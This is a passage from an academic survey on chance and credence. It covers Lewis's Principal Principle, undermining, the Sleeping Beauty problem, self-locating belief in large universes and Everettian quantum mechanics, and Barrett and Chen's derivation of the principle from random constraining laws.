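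Vranas replies that this reasoning proves too much, because it would rule out reasonable credence in any false proposition. Suppose it didn't rain in Quito yesterday, and let "our world" name this particular world. The proposition that it didn't rain in Quito yesterday in our world is then necessarily true, because it concerns one particular world and stays true whichever world we consider. By the same reasoning, everyone should be certain of it, so nobody could reasonably have any credence that it rained.

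Vranas's defence works for people who are unsure exactly how patterns of events determine chances, which in practice is everyone. But it doesn't save the original principle for someone who is certain how they do, and Vranas agrees that such a person should give the combination no credence. In the world with two tosses, the principle gives a total credence of 1/2, given L, to getting two heads or two tails. Obeying it requires being at least 50% confident, given L, that the frequency theory is false. On the best-system account, the required doubt becomes tiny in a long history, but the person must still have some doubt about a philosophical theory in order to have the credences about coin tosses that the principle requires.

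Ismael instead blames the step of conditioning on the law. In her view, someone who uses a law to form expectations doesn't need to add "this law is true" to their evidence, just as someone who draws a logical inference doesn't need to add the rule of inference as a premise. On a Humean view, people also can't be certain of the law, because it depends partly on the future and they learn only from the past. They should average the chances that the possible laws give to A, weighted by their credence in each law, as Lewis's spectator did with three possible chances of heads.

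John Roberts made a similar proposal but kept the conditioning step. Ismael compares Roberts's version to the instruction to keep up with traffic and never speed, which works until the traffic exceeds the speed limit.

Ismael's rule handles a coin that someone might toss again tomorrow, but it fails for a history of known length. Suppose someone accepts the frequency theory and knows that there will be exactly two tosses. The possible chances of heads are 0, 1/2 and 1, and they have credences of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 in these. The rule sets their credence in two heads at

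1/4 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 1 = 3/8.

But two heads occur exactly when the chance of heads is 1, and the person's credence in that is 1/4. The two numbers agree only if the person has zero credence that the chance is 1/2.

Ismael answers that chance theories normally give probabilities to finite strings of events and not to complete histories, because more events might always follow. That is true of a law about radioactive decay, but a universe-wide law like the Mentaculus gives probabilities to complete histories, including those in which a Humean would count it as false. Her reformulation therefore avoids the problem for the laws Lewis had in mind, but not for universe-wide laws.

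### Quantities that fit Lewis's role exactly

Lewis thought that nothing in a Humean world could obey the original principle exactly. Frank Arntzenius and Ned Hall argue that something must, and we can see how by giving a new name to one side of the New Principle. Let μ*(A) stand for μ(A | L). The New Principle then becomes

Cr(A | L) = μ*(A),

which has the same form as the original rule, with μ* as the chance.

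But μ* behaves too strangely to be chance. In the world with four tosses, the μ* chance of heads is 1/2 on the first toss, 1/3 after one head, and 0 after HTH, even though the coin and the way it is tossed stay the same. In a universe like ours, the μ* chance that a tritium atom decays this year would depend very slightly on how atoms in distant galaxies had decayed. Physicists expect two atoms in the same state to have the same chance of decaying, however distant atoms have decayed. Arntzenius and Hall conclude that we know more about chance than just its connection with credence.

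Their argument gives the Humean some comfort. Lewis was troubled that nothing perfectly deserved to be called chance, but the perfect candidate is something nobody would want to give that name, so a slight mismatch with the original principle may be acceptable. However, under the New Principle, people must still match their credences to μ*. If μ* is too strange to be chance even though it guides belief exactly, a critic can ask why the Humean's chances deserve the name when they guide belief only approximately.

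Vranas thinks the original Principal Principle and the New Principle are compatible. He derives both from the principle that if you know B, and know that the chance of A given B is x, your credence in A should be x, whatever other admissible evidence you have. This gives the original principle if B is trivial, and the New Principle if B includes the chance law. Vranas argues that the original principle holds exactly in ordinary cases, because some information about the future is admissible. For example, learning that the toss after next will land heads shouldn't change your credence about the next toss.

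This argument is weaker when a person knows the frequencies. Vranas considers someone who knows that two of the five tosses so far landed heads, and that half of all the tosses ever made land heads. He points out that they don't know the proportion of heads among future tosses, because they don't know how many there will be. But if the total is finite, heads must outnumber tails by exactly one among the future tosses. Someone who thinks the total is finite, and has no reason to distinguish one future toss from another, should be more than 50% confident that the next toss will land heads. Their credence should be exactly 50% only if they are sure that the tosses will go on forever.

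The New Principle also concerns only credence, but undermining conflicts with other beliefs about chance as well. If a coin has some chance of landing heads ten million times in a row, it seems that this could happen while the chance stayed the same. Bhogal and Hicks, in *What Chance Doesn't Know*, propose that Humeans treat such a world as scientifically possible but metaphysically impossible. They compare it to a world that contains only one particle, moving in a straight line under Newton's laws. Physicists readily consider that world, but on the best-system account it can't exist, because "everything moves in a straight line" would be a simpler law there and just as informative.

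On this proposal, chance gives probability to impossible worlds where the coin lands heads every time and the chance of heads is still 50%. It never gives probability to a situation in which the chances are different. This single change deals with both kinds of conflict. But for the original principle to hold, people must also give some credence to these impossible worlds, and a Humean who is certain of the best-system account may find that hard to accept.

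### Chances that don't depend on what happens

Non-Humeans don't face the problem. If chance is a separate fact about the world, both tosses can land heads even though the chance of heads on each is 1/2. No history that the law allows would make the law false, so we can set μ(L) at 1. Then μ(A | L) equals μ(A), so the New Principle gives the same credences as the original one.

The handout argues for this view by considering a particular sequence of 100 tosses with 50 heads. A coin with a 50% chance of heads could produce it, and so could a coin with a one-in-three chance, although the sequence is about 360 times as probable for the fair coin. So it seems that a world whose whole history is this sequence could have either chance of heads. The argument assumes that if a chance law is true, there is no chance of its being false. A Humean will reject that assumption, because it fails in cases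 of undermining.

This leaves the familiar mystery of why such a separate fact should guide anyone's beliefs about events. Hoefer (2007), in *The Third Way on Objective Probability*, adds that arguments from frequencies to such chances are usually circular. If a coin lands heads 60 times in 100, we conclude that its chance of heads is probably near 60% because a result like this would be very unlikely otherwise. But we are entitled to doubt a hypothesis that makes the result unlikely only if our credences should already follow chances, which is the principle we wanted to justify. A non-Humean can accept the principle as basic and keep its original form, while a Humean can say more about why credences should follow chances, but can justify only a slightly different rule.

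Everett's version of quantum mechanics suggests a way to reduce chance to something else while avoiding undermining. Saunders (2021), in *The Everett Interpretation*, identifies chances with the weights of the branches into which the universe divides. Weights are part of the quantum state, so chance reduces to something that isn't itself chancy, as Humeans want. But the weights don't depend on how often each result occurs in any one branch. If someone measures the spin of 1,000 particles, there is a branch in which every result is "up", and people there will be badly misled about the weights. This approach requires accepting that every possible result happens, and some of Everett's defenders deny that the weights are chances.

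### Infinite histories

A Humean might hope that undermining disappears if history never ends. Suppose the doubling universe runs forever, and its law is the uniform distribution over starting numbers whenever the proportion of heads converges to one half. The starting numbers for which the proportion does not converge to one half have a total length of zero, so the law gives itself probability 1. The old and new rules then agree.

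Infinite histories cause a different problem. Lewis measured how well a system fits by the probability it gives to the actual history. A fair coin has a probability of 1/2ⁿ of producing any particular sequence of n tosses, which approaches zero as n grows. So if a world contains infinitely many tosses, half of them heads, a law with a 50% chance of heads and a law with a 70% chance both give its history a probability of zero. The two laws fit equally well by Lewis's measure, although the 50% law is obviously much better. The philosopher Adam Elga called this the zero-fit problem.

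Lewis suggested giving the actual history an infinitesimal probability instead of zero. Elga argued that this doesn't help, because a law's ordinary probabilities don't determine which infinitesimal each infinite history should receive. We could choose the infinitesimals so that the 70% law fits better than the 50% law, without changing any probability that a physicist could test.

When the tosses come one after another, we can compare the laws on longer and longer initial stretches of history. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the 50% law has given the results about 6,000 times as much probability as the 70% law, and this factor keeps growing. But if infinitely many tosses happen at the same time, spread across an infinite space, there is no single right order in which to count them. Counting two heads for every tail makes the proportion of heads approach two thirds, while counting heads and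 tails alternately makes it approach one half.

Elga's solution is to replace fit with typicality. A law does well by this standard if it gives high probabilities to certain test propositions that are true of the world, such as "the proportion of heads settles to one half". The 50% law gives this proposition a probability of 1, and the 70% law gives it a probability of 0. The tests have to be limited to fairly simple propositions, because every infinite sequence belongs to some set of probability zero, so no law could pass every conceivable test. Elga uses these tests to judge which law is best, whereas Barrett and colleagues make similar tests part of the law itself, so that a history that fails them is impossible.

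## Not knowing where in the universe one is

As the doubling universe showed, a law over histories gives no probability to "it is now the first tick". Anyone who wants a credence about their own place in the universe needs a further rule.

Philosophers call beliefs of this kind self-locating. Lewis noticed in 1980 that they complicated his account, because someone can be sure what sort of world they live in without being sure who, where or when they are. He thought a fully general theory would replace possible worlds with something like W. V. Quine's centred worlds. A centred world is a possible world with one person and one time marked in it, so "it is Monday" is the set of centred worlds whose marked time is a Monday. Lewis then ignored the matter for the rest of the paper. As Meacham notes, Lewis's theory also assigns chances only to sets of ordinary worlds.

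### Sleeping Beauty

Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000) made the gap hard to ignore with a puzzle. Researchers put a volunteer, Beauty, to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and a drug makes her forget the Monday waking. Beauty knows all this. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

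Elga argues for 1/3:

1. Suppose Beauty learned that the coin landed tails. A Monday waking and a Tuesday waking would feel exactly alike to her, so she should be equally confident of each. Her credence in "tails and Monday" therefore equals her credence in "tails and Tuesday".
2. The researchers wake her on Monday whatever happens, so they might as well toss the coin on Monday night. If Beauty learned that it was Monday, she would be thinking about a fair coin that nobody had tossed yet, and should be 1/2 confident of heads. Her credence in "heads and Monday" therefore equals her credence in "tails and Monday".
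3. The three credences are equal and add up to 1, so each is 1/3.

Strangely, Beauty is 1/2 confident of heads on Sunday and certain that she will be 1/3 confident on Monday, although she will learn nothing new about what the world is like. Elga attributes the change to her position in time, which has become relevant to how the coin landed. When she wakes, her confidence in heads is 1/2 given that it is Monday and 0 given that it is Tuesday. She is 2/3 confident that it is Monday, so her overall confidence in heads is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3.

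Lewis replied in 2001 that Beauty should keep her credence in heads at 1/2, because she knew all along that she would wake. He accepted Elga's first step, so he divided her credence in tails equally between the two days.

| | Elga | Lewis |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and Monday | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Tails and Monday | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Tails and Tuesday | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Credence in heads after learning that it is Monday | 1/2 | 2/3 |

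The last row follows by conditioning. For Lewis it is 1/2 divided by 3/4, so he held that Beauty, on learning that it is Monday, should be 2/3 confident that a fair coin will land heads when it is tossed that night.

Lewis reconciled this with the Principal Principle by classifying "it is Monday" as inadmissible, because it gives Beauty information about the future. Elga's answer also needs an exception, since Beauty knows that the chance of heads is 1/2 but is only 1/3 confident of heads on waking. According to Schwarz's *Wilhelm and Lando on centred credence and chance*, people who accept 1/3 usually say that her inadmissible evidence is that she is awake now. So the two sides disagree about which self-locating evidence allows Beauty's credence to differ from the known chance.

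Hall's test of independence under the chances can't settle whether Beauty's self-locating evidence is admissible, because the chances give no probability to "it is Monday" or "I am awake now". They do give probability 1 to "Beauty wakes at least once", however the coin lands, but nobody disputes that this proposition is admissible.

### A chance that it is Monday

Wilhelm, in *Centering the Principal Principle*, blames the principle itself. If it applies to Beauty both before and after she learns the day, her credence in heads is 1/2 each time. She also knows that she will never be awake on Tuesday if the coin lands heads. Her credence in heads on waking is therefore

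C(heads) = C(Monday) × C(heads | Monday) = C(Monday) × 1/2.

This equals 1/2 only if C(Monday) is 1, so Beauty would have to be certain that it is Monday, even though a Tuesday waking would feel the same. Wilhelm derives the same result from the New Principle and from Ismael's rule. He also rejects Lewis's way of avoiding this result, because "it is Monday" seems to be about the present.

His repair keeps the form of Lewis's formula but lets centred propositions have chances, and these chances can differ from person to person. When Beauty wakes, her centred chance of heads is 1/3, and after she learns that it is Monday it is 1/2. The ordinary chance that the coin lands heads is 1/2 throughout.

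Wilhelm gives two ways of finding centred chances. One is to decide which credences are reasonable and work backwards to the chances, but this couldn't persuade anyone who agrees with Lewis. The other uses the best-system account. In a world where everybody goes through Beauty's experiment every week, about two thirds of the wakings on which people don't know the day would be Monday wakings, and a good summary of that world would include this fact. The centred chance that it is Monday, for someone who has just woken, would then be 2/3.

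Schwarz doubts that there was a problem to repair. Wilhelm's derivation treats Beauty's evidence on Monday as a complete history of the world so far, but her evidence also includes "I am awake now". Anyone who accepts 1/3 can call that extra evidence inadmissible, and then the principle doesn't require a credence of 1/2 on waking. Schwarz also objects that "the coin lands heads" doesn't change its truth value within a world, so it isn't a centred proposition and can't have a second chance besides its ordinary one. Wilhelm distinguishes heads as considered at a time during the experiment from heads as considered at any time. But Beauty knows that she is in the experiment, so she must be equally confident of both. She then has a credence of 1/3 in a proposition whose ordinary chance she knows to be 1/2, and Wilhelm still has to explain why her credence shouldn't match that chance.

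Schwarz also points out that a seventh of all days are Mondays, so it isn't obvious from the frequencies why the chance that it is Monday should be 2/3. Getting 2/3 depends on counting only wakings of a certain kind.

Schwarz shows that people who accept 1/3 can do without centred chances by adding a second fair coin, which the researchers toss on Tuesday and which affects nothing. The four combinations of results and two days make eight possibilities. The Principal Principle gives each combination a credence of 1/4, and an even split between the days gives each possibility 1/8. Being awake rules out the two in which it is Tuesday and the Monday coin landed heads. Of the six equally likely possibilities left, two have heads on the Monday coin and three have heads on whichever coin the researchers toss today. So Beauty is 1/3 confident that Monday's coin lands heads and 1/2 confident that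 today's coin does. On Lewis's numbers, she would be 5/8 confident that today's coin lands heads, even if the researchers showed it to her and told her it was fair.

### Is "I exist" evidence?

*Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability* (Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) traces the two answers to different initial credences over centred worlds. Before having any evidence, a person should allow for the possibility of never existing. The table shows two ways to do this for Beauty's experiment, in a toy model that counts each waking as one possible location.

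| Possibility | Existing is evidence about the world | Existing is not evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, and I am awake on Monday | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Heads, and I never exist | 1/4 | 0 |
| Tails, and I am awake on Monday | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Tails, and I am awake on Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Both columns give heads a total of 1/2, as the chance requires. Ruling out "I never exist" gives Elga's credences in the first column and Lewis's in the second. Dogramaci and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose someone's initial credences match the chances, still match the chances of future tosses on the supposition that it is a particular day, and give no possibility a credence of zero. Then that person must treat "I exist" as evidence about what the universe is like.

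The second column is also sensitive to irrelevant details. If we count Beauty's waking on Sunday as a location too, the heads world has two locations with a credence of 1/4 each, and the tails world has three with 1/6 each. On Sunday, before the experiment, she should be 3/5 confident of heads. When she wakes during the experiment, she should be 3/7 confident, and adding more wakings outside the experiment moves this credence towards 1/3.

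But treating existence as evidence favours universes with many inhabitants. Dorr and Arntzenius (2016), in *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, discuss a case from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A machine creates one person in cell 1 and then tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the machine creates 99 more people, in cells 2 to 100. You are one of these people, and you discover that you are in cell 1. If existence isn't evidence, you were 1/2 confident of heads beforehand, and your credence should now be

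(0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/101.

If you treat your existence as evidence, you were 100/101 confident of heads beforehand and should now be 1/2 confident. That answer sounds better, but Dorr and Arntzenius think it is absurd to treat existence as evidence in general. Nobody knows how easily intelligent life evolves, yet if the universe is finite, the rule would already make us confident, without any astronomical evidence, that an average galaxy contains many inhabited solar systems. They prefer to accept 1/101.

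### Testing theories when someone sees everything

These puzzles matter to physicists because they may arise outside experiments with amnesia. The universe may be so large that other observers have exactly the same evidence as we do. If so, the evidence for ordinary theories depends on a rule about self-location.

Suppose one theory gives a coin a 0.9 chance of heads and another gives it 0.5. A laboratory tosses the coin ten times and gets ten heads. The probability of this is about 0.349 on the first theory and 0.00098 on the second, so the result favours the first by about 357 to 1. Now suppose that many laboratories do the experiment, and a physicist conditions only on the fact that at least one of them got ten heads.

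| Number of laboratories | Probability that someone gets ten heads, if the chance is 0.9 | The same, if the chance is 0.5 | Factor favouring 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.349 | 0.00098 | 357 |
| 10 | 0.986 | 0.0097 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.624 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.0 |

With a million laboratories, the evidence is worthless. In practice the physicist knows much more, such as the laboratory's address and the colour of its walls. If only one laboratory fits the full description, the factor is 357 again. Dorr and Arntzenius point out that this remedy fails in a universe so large that every description, however detailed, fits many laboratories. The physicist then has to use the evidence "I got ten heads", to which the theory assigns no probability.

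Srednicki and Hartle (2009), in *Science in a Very Large Universe*, propose making the missing assumption explicit. Physicists would combine a theory with a xerographic distribution, which assigns a probability to our being each of the observers in our situation, and test the two together. Their example is a universe that goes through many cycles, each either red or blue. Every cycle is red on one theory, and only some are on the other. We see red. If there are 1,000 cycles, 100 of them red on the second theory, somebody almost certainly sees red on both theories, so the fact that somebody sees red favours neither. If we are equally likely to be any observer, the probability that we see red is 1 on the first theory and 0.1 on the second, so our evidence favours the first by 10 to 1. If we are equally likely to be any observer who sees red, our evidence favours neither theory.

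Srednicki and Hartle treat the distribution over our possible locations as a hypothesis that competes with others, and think observation favours typicality no more than atypicality. The strength of the evidence then depends on how much credence someone gives each distribution. Someone who divides their credence equally between the two distributions in this example should count seeing red as favouring the all-red theory by only 1 / 0.55, or about 1.8 to 1. The distribution that makes us certain to see what we see always fits the data at least as well as any other, so observation can't refute it.

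Dorr and Arntzenius propose a rule for any hypothesis on which observers' lives have a finite total length. Given such a hypothesis, a reasonable person's initial credence that they have some feature must equal the expected proportion of all observers' time that is lived by observers with that feature. For the laboratories, this restores the factor of 357, because the expected proportion of experimenters who get ten heads is 0.349 on one theory and 0.00098 on the other. In an infinite universe, the proportion is undefined without a cut-off, as it was for inflation.

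The physicist Sean Carroll objects that the rule makes astronomy too easy. Imagine two theories that differ only in whether ten trillion intelligent lizards live near the star Tau Ceti. If the only other observers are on Earth, then under the rule, our being human is strong evidence against the lizards. Dorr and Arntzenius reply by replacing the lizards with people whose DNA has three or more kinds of base pair. If we hadn't yet examined our own DNA, finding only two kinds would clearly count against a theory on which nearly everyone has more, and they see no important difference between counting kinds of base pair and noticing that one isn't a lizard. *Self-locating priors, primary intensions, and cosmological measures* suggests a different answer. If we pick out a star by pointing at it, the hypothesis that trillions of lizards live there implies that they live somewhere other than where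 we are. We aren't especially likely to be lizards on that hypothesis, so our being human is no evidence against it.

The rule also counts against theories that predict huge numbers of Boltzmann brains, isolated observers that form by random fluctuation and soon vanish, because nearly all of them would have experiences unlike ours. A harder case is a theory on which most observers with exactly our evidence are Boltzmann brains. Someone who gives equal credence to every location within a world can't accept such a theory and also believe that they are an ordinary person. Dogramaci and colleagues consider giving less credence to being a deceived observer, say a tenth as much as to being an undeceived one. But suppose an ordinary person lives on Monday, and Tuesday's only inhabitant will be deceived if a fair coin tossed on Monday night lands heads, and not deceived if it lands tails. If existence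 isn't evidence, a person who knows that it is Monday should then be 20/31, or about 65%, confident of heads. Treating existence as evidence brings the credence back to 1/2.

Adlam (2024) argues in *Against Self-Location* that no way of assigning credences about pure self-location is rationally compelling, and that this may undermine some reasoning about multiverses and Boltzmann brains. As the laboratories example shows, a physicist who went further and used no such credences at all could learn almost nothing from experiments in a large enough universe.

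### When every result happens

In Everett's version of quantum mechanics, self-location matters in every laboratory measurement. Suppose a measurement on a particle gives "up" a weight of 1/3 and "down" a weight of 2/3. There will be a branch for each result, and each branch will contain a copy of the experimenter. The law implies that someone sees "up" and that someone sees "down", so the Law-to-Credence Principle gives each of these claims a credence of 1. Experimenters nevertheless use the Born rule, which treats the weights as probabilities.

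Wallace (2002), in *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited*, divides the difficulty in two. The incoherence problem is how a measurement's result can be uncertain if every result occurs. The quantitative problem is why the probabilities should equal the branch weights. Ridley (2025), in *Many Retrocausal Worlds*, thinks recent accounts still face both problems, and that self-locating probability can solve the first. After the measurement but before looking, the experimenter is in one branch and doesn't know which. Wilhelm (2022), in *Centering the Everett Interpretation*, accordingly takes quantum probabilities to be objective chances of centred propositions. On the corresponding Principal Principle, if the branches containing a result have a total weight of x, one's credence in being in one of them should be x.

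Suppose "up" has weight 1/3 and "down" has weight 2/3. Equal credence in every branch would give "up" 1/2 instead of 1/3, and the number of branches isn't well defined anyway, so defenders of the Born rule look for an argument from the weights. One common strategy starts with two branches of equal weight. Swapping them leaves the quantum state essentially unchanged, so there is no reason to favour either. Now suppose a device in the "down" branch makes a further measurement with two equally weighted results. There are then three branches of weight 1/3, and "up" occurs in one of them. If branches of equal weight deserve equal credence, and the extra measurement shouldn't affect credence in "up", that credence is 1/3.

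Wallace and the physicist David Deutsch derive the Born rule from the preferences of a rational person betting on the outcomes of measurements. Wallace argues that the resulting principle is at least as defensible as Lewis's, because nobody has a really convincing argument that ordinary chances should guide action. Brown and Ben Porath deny that the Deutsch–Wallace theorem justifies the Principal Principle.

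Adlam and Barandes (2026), in *Against Many Worlds*, argue that no route to the Born rule can work. They say the rule can't be a basic law because branches emerge from the quantum state, so the properties of branches have to follow from that state. Adding the rule as a law would be like deriving tables from chemistry and then adding an axiom that all tables are yellow. They also argue that the rule can't follow from laws that don't mention probability.

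Their objection to symmetry arguments is that a symmetry matters only if it belongs to a process that selects a result. If 43 of the 100 marbles in a jar are red, there is still no probability of red until someone draws a marble, and that probability depends on how they draw. In Everett's theory, nothing selects a branch. This is a serious objection to treating weights as chances. But if it also rules out credences about one's branch, it rules out Beauty's credences about which waking is the present one, because nothing selects that either. Adlam's scepticism about self-location allows her to accept that consequence, though someone who finds Elga's first step obvious has reason to resist it.

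Adlam and Barandes also attack the arguments from rational betting. These often rely on a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone whose credences break the rules. But in some branches the bookmaker fails to collect, so the loss isn't guaranteed. An Everettian who ignores those branches because their weights are tiny is assuming the Born rule, since tiny weight means low probability only if that rule holds.

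The remaining argument appeals to experience. The Born rule has worked so far, so perhaps we should expect it to keep working. Adlam and Barandes answer that, for almost any pattern of past results, there are branches where it continues and branches where it stops. To expect it to continue in ours, we have to assume that we are in a branch where it does, which is nearly the same as assuming the Born rule. Srednicki and Hartle would allow such an assumption as part of the theory under test. Wilhelm would make it part of the best system, as a simple summary of where observers generally find themselves. But every sequence of results occurs in some branch, so "generally" already has to mean "in branches with most of the weight".

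## Deriving the principle, and whether anyone can follow it

The rules of probability alone don't require anyone to match their credences to known chances, and Lewis thought that any theory of chance must explain why people should. According to *From Chance to Credence*, anyone who identifies chance with some other feature of the world, such as a propensity, must explain why knowing about that feature should constrain people's expectations in this way. Some philosophers accept the Principal Principle as basic, while others have tried to derive it, which is hard to do without assuming it.

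### Accuracy and indifference

Richard Pettigrew's 2012 derivation starts from the idea that people should want accurate credences. We can measure inaccuracy with a penalty equal to the square of the gap between a person's credence in heads and the truth, which is 1 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the chance of heads is 70%. The table shows the average penalty for three credences, with the two results weighted first by their chances and then by the credences of someone who is 90% confident of heads.

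| Credence in heads | Average penalty, weighted by the chances | Average penalty, weighted by a 90% credence in heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.09 |

According to the chances, a credence of 70% has the lowest average penalty. Pettigrew proves more generally that if someone's credences break the principle, some other credences have a lower average penalty according to every possible chance function. He concludes that the person's credences are irrational.

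Barrett and Chen mention an objection by Fabrizio Cariani and Matthew Kotzen, who suspect that the argument relies on the deference to chance that it is supposed to justify. As the last column shows, someone who is 90% confident of heads expects their own credence to do best. Pettigrew can persuade them to change only if they agree that the chances are the right weights, and someone who doesn't already defer to chance has no obvious reason to agree.

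Wolfgang Schwarz's 2014 argument applies to Humean chances. If a claim about chance is a claim about the pattern of events, then learning the chance of heads tells a person roughly what proportion of the tosses land heads. A person who is indifferent about the order of the results should then have a credence in heads on each toss equal to that proportion. Like Loewer's argument about ten tosses, this one needs a principle of indifference. Barrett and Chen object that such principles are especially hard to apply to infinite histories, because we have to choose a measure before we can spread credence evenly. In the doubling universe, for example, we could spread credence evenly over the starting number or over its square. If we choose the first because it is the law's measure, we have already used the Principal Principle.

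### Laws that rule out deviant histories

Barrett and Chen derive the principle by first changing what a probabilistic law says. In an earlier paper, Barrett and Chen (2023), in *Algorithmic Randomness and Probabilistic Laws*, consider an ordinary law for an infinite sequence of coin tosses:

L: each toss is independent and has a 50% probability of landing heads.

This law gives probability zero to every particular infinite sequence, including the one in which every toss lands heads, and one of these sequences has to occur. So L doesn't rule out any sequence, even one with 90% heads or one in which the proportion of heads never settles down. Barrett and Chen call a world "maverick" if its sequence has the wrong frequencies or follows a simple pattern. If L were true in such a world, someone who saw every toss could still have no evidence for L.

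They replace L with a constraining law:

L*: the infinite sequence of tosses is Martin-Löf random relative to the fair-coin measure.

The mathematician Per Martin-Löf defined this kind of randomness in 1966 using tests. A test is a series of sets of sequences, U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on, where a single computer program can describe all the sets and the measure of Uₙ is at most 1/2ⁿ. A sequence fails the test if it belongs to every set. For example, let Uₙ contain the sequences whose first n tosses alternate between heads and tails, starting with heads. The measure of Uₙ is 1/2ⁿ, and the sequence that continues this pattern forever belongs to every set, so it fails. A sequence is Martin-Löf random if it passes every test. We can list all the tests because we can list all the programs, so the sequences that fail at least one test have a total measure of zero.

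In a random sequence, exactly half the tosses land heads in the long run, but a sequence can have this frequency without being random. Barrett and Chen describe one that cycles forever through a thousand heads, a thousand tails and a thousand random tosses. Half the tosses land heads, and no program can generate the whole sequence, but a gambler who noticed the pattern could win an unlimited amount of money, so L* forbids it.

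L* allows every finite string of results, because randomness is a property of the whole infinite sequence. A random sequence can begin with a million heads, for example. So we could not learn from any finite number of tosses whether L or L* is true.

### From the law to a credence in one toss

The derivation also assumes that the person's credences are exchangeable, meaning that their credence in a sequence of tosses depends only on how many heads and tails it contains, not on their order. They are then equally confident of HHT, HTH and THH. Someone with exchangeable credences can still learn from the tosses. The spectator who thinks a coin's chance of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6 has exchangeable credences, but expects heads more strongly after seeing heads.

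The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that if someone has exchangeable credences about an endless sequence, their credences are the same as those of someone who thinks that a coin with a fixed but unknown bias is producing it. Their credence in a particular sequence with s heads in n tosses is the average of

θˢ × (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ

over all possible values of θ, weighted by their credence that θ is the long-run frequency of heads. The theorem also implies that they are certain that there is a long-run frequency.

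Barrett and Chen's proof has four steps:

1. A person accepts L*, and their credences about the tosses, given L*, are exchangeable.
2. By de Finetti's theorem, these credences are a mixture of coins with different biases, weighted by the person's credence in each long-run frequency.
3. L* logically implies that the long-run frequency is one half. A person who is certain of L* must therefore give this frequency a credence of 1 and all others 0.
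4. Only the fair coin is left in the mixture, so the person's credence in any particular sequence of n tosses is 1/2ⁿ. This is the probability that the law's measure gives it.

The probabilities of finite sequences determine the probabilities of all other events in the sequence, so the person obeys the Law-to-Credence Principle for L*. The table compares this person with the spectator.

| | Spectator who is unsure between 0.4 and 0.6 | Person who is certain of L* |
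|---|---|---|
| Credence in HHH | 0.140 | 0.125 |
| Credence in HTH | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Credence in a third head after two heads | 0.538 | 0.500 |

The last row shows resiliency. Once the person is certain of L*, earlier tosses don't change their credence in later ones.

### What the proof assumes

The same proof doesn't work for L. L gives probability 1 to the set of sequences in which half the tosses land heads, but it doesn't imply that the actual sequence belongs to that set. To be certain that it does, a person needs the premise that one should have credence 1 in an event with probability 1, which is an instance of the Principal Principle. With L*, the person only has to believe what follows logically from the law.

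Neither of Barrett and Chen's assumptions by itself implies the Principal Principle. Someone who accepts L* could still be nearly certain that the first million tosses will all land heads. This would violate the principle but not L*, which allows the sequence to begin in any way. Exchangeability doesn't favour any particular frequency, and de Finetti used it to argue that we don't need objective chances.

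Barrett and Chen defend exchangeability as a precise form of induction, which physicists rely on when they assume that Monday's electrons behave like Friday's. Nobody has a non-circular justification for induction, but science couldn't proceed without it, and Barrett and Chen think we are entitled to assume exchangeability for the same reason.

A critic could reply that the derivation depends almost entirely on assuming exchangeability, since L* is compatible with many different credences and the only exchangeable one is the one the Principal Principle requires. But a person can have a reason for exchangeability that doesn't involve chance, namely that they know of nothing that distinguishes one toss from another. I think this makes the derivation an advance, because it explains deference to chance by something we already need. It only helps people who believe in constraining laws, though,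 and someone who believes L still needs the extra premise.

The proof uses only the frequency that L* implies, not the other requirements of randomness. Randomness still matters because it allows exchangeable credences. A law that heads and tails alternate forever also implies a frequency of one half, but someone certain of that law can't be equally confident of HTH and HHT. Schwarz made a similar point about frequentist laws that forbid particular finite strings.

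Randomness also helps people who aren't sure that order is irrelevant. A sticky coin that repeats its previous result 80% of the time lands heads on half its tosses in the long run, but HHHT has a probability of 0.064 and HHTH only 0.016. Someone who divides their credence between an ordinary coin and a sticky one can't rule out the sticky one by learning the frequency of heads. L* rules it out, because in a sequence that is random relative to the fair-coin measure, heads follows heads only half the time. Barrett and Chen also prove a version of the principle for laws like the sticky coin's, using a relative of de Finetti's theorem for sequences in which each result depends on the one before.

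### A universe with 2¹⁰⁰ trials

Nobody can toss a coin forever, but Barrett and Chen reply that many cosmological theories represent the elementary events of the universe as an unending sequence. They also prove an approximate result for finite histories.

They consider a universe with 2¹⁰⁰ trials, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, of which a person examines 2¹⁰, or 1,024. There is no standard definition of randomness for finite strings, so they stipulate one. The law requires the frequency of heads to be within about 2⁻⁴⁷ of one half and the string to be nearly incompressible, meaning that the shortest program that prints it is at most 2⁵⁰ bits shorter than the string.

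Learning this law makes the person's credences slightly non-exchangeable, because the law excludes the string 1010...10 but allows jumbled strings with the same number of ones. Barrett and Chen therefore average the credences over all reorderings, apply a finite version of de Finetti's theorem, and compare the result with a fair coin. Each step can add a small error.

| Source of the difference from a fair coin | Largest possible difference |
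|---|---|
| Excluding strings with patterns | about 2 to the power −2⁵⁰ |
| Applying the theorem to a finite sequence | 4 × 2¹⁰ / 2¹⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁸⁸ |
| Allowing frequencies slightly different from one half | 2¹⁰ × 2⁻⁴⁷ = 2⁻³⁷ |

The total is about 2⁻³⁷, or 1 in 137 billion, and it shrinks to zero as the number of trials grows. The result is useful only if the person examines a small part of the history. If they examined half the trials, the second error would be 2, which constrains nothing because no two probabilities differ by more than 1. The limit also barely constrains the probabilities of individual sequences of 1,024 results, since each has a chance of 2⁻¹⁰²⁴, far smaller than the permitted error.

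### Undermining again

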